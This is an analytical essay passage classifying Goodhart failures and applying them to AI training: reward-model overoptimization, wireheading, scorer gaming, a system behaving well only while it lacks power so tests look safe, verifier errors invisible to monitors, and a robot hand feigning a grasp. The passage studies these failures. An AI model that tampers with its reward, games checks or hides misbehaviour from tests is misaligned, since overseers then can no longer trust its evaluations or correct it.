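Anyone who makes a claim about the order of the four failures also assumes that people can tell them apart. Critics have objected to the first and last categories in the order.

One objection is that regressional failure is hardly an example of Goodhart's law. If players' average ability rises with height across the whole range, height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. The correlation weakens among the very tall, but that happens whenever you look at a narrow range of any measure. The best reply is that people underestimate how far those who score highest on a measure fall short on the actual goal, so the category is worth keeping as a warning about what to expect, though it gives no reason to select differently.

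The "adversarial" category seems too broad. The other three categories describe statistical relationships, while this one describes who is involved, so a case can belong to both this category and another. It also groups very different mistakes. Executives who inflate earnings to collect a bonus are falsifying information. An agent that is supposed to learn to cross a room, but finds penalties everywhere, may learn to walk out of bounds immediately because that ends the episode. The agent hasn't deceived anyone, and the remedy is to fix the penalties.

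Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* proposes sorting failures by what the designer got wrong about cause and effect. A structural error is a mistake about what affects what. For example, researchers developed Alzheimer's drugs that target amyloid plaques, but the plaques may be only a symptom. In a functional error, the designer has the right connections but the wrong formula, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. In an error about randomness, the designer misjudges chance, as when planners underestimate how often extremely severe accidents happen.

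Each kind of error can arise in three ways. The designer's model may have been wrong from the start, it may have gone out of date, or the designer's own action may have made it inaccurate. Errors caused by outsiders gaming a score fall under the second, or arguably the third if the outsiders are reacting to the designer's rule, so adversarial failure is no longer a separate category.

Mateusz counts something as a Goodhart failure only if the result is disappointing and the designer, on learning why, would have acted differently. Pure bell-curve noise doesn't qualify, because the top-scoring draft is still the best choice, so this definition supports the critics of the regressional category. The typology is useful for deciding what to investigate, but less useful for deciding how hard to optimize, because limits are mostly for designers who don't know which part of their model is wrong and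 so can't correct it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses answer length to illustrate two of the original types: extremal failure, where answers stop improving with length beyond the tested range, and causal failure, where the extra length adds nothing. In Mateusz's terms, the first is a functional error and the second a structural one, so the two are distinct in theory.

Separating extremal from causal failure in practice takes an experiment. Developers could expand 300-word answers to 500 words, within the tested range, and ask readers to rate both versions. If readers rate the longer answers higher, any failure at 5,000 words is extremal; otherwise, the error is causal. The result depends on how the developers lengthen the answers, since adding facts and adding filler are different interventions on length.

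Wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal, is harder to classify. *Embedded Agency* suggests that it could be extremal, because typical actions leave the signal alone while the highest-scoring ones seize it. It could also be causal, because seizing the signal breaks the link between reward and good behaviour, or it could be a fifth type. The paper raises the same question about a system that changes what people want to make them easier to satisfy, for instance with a drug that makes them care only about the drug.

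### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

The quantilizer's cap applies no matter which of the four failures is occurring, but the right remedy for removing a failure, rather than just making it rarer, depends on which one it is.

In the earlier example, quality peaks at 1,000 words. Developers who wrongly diagnose a causal error will remove length from the score. If the answers then stay at around 300 words, their quality is about 6, compared with 8 at 1,000 words. The opposite mistake is to treat padding as an extremal problem and cap answers at 500 words. The score still rewards padding up to the cap, so the system pads every answer to 500 words.

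Mistaking gaming for noise may be worse, because the advice for noise is to pick the highest score, and that selects whoever games the scorer best. A developer who treats manipulation by the system as ordinary extremal failure may set q by counting bad outputs in tests. If the system behaves well whenever it lacks power, the count will be zero and any q will look safe.

For wireheading, it is more useful to ask how the system evaluates its plans. If it predicts the score a plan will eventually receive, tampering with the scorer rates very highly. If it instead applies its current scorer to the predicted outcome, tampering scores poorly, so this motive for it disappears. *Embedded Agency* describes it as striking that this change works where many attempts to restrain the system don't. The change doesn't remove the motive to alter what people want, and the designer still has to supply a good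 scorer.

Good behaviour can also mislead a developer. One test in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* checks whether a system allows people to interrupt it. Models earned a high hidden reward on this test because they had misunderstood the environment. A developer who mistook this for a safe disposition might relax a limit that was still needed.

We can't settle any of this from scores alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that when a checker passes some wrong answers, the complete training record looks the same as it would if those answers were all right. A monitor using only that record can't detect the errors, and a regularizer using only that record can't guarantee fewer of them without risking the loss of correct answers. An audit helps because it establishes whether an accepted answer is really correct. In the paper's experiments, including one with a language model, auditing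 some of the answers and adjusting training accordingly reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

An auditor can catch a wrong answer without first deciding which type of failure produced it, unless the answer fools the auditor too. A system doesn't always have to be sophisticated to do that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* mentions a robotic hand from 2017 that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.
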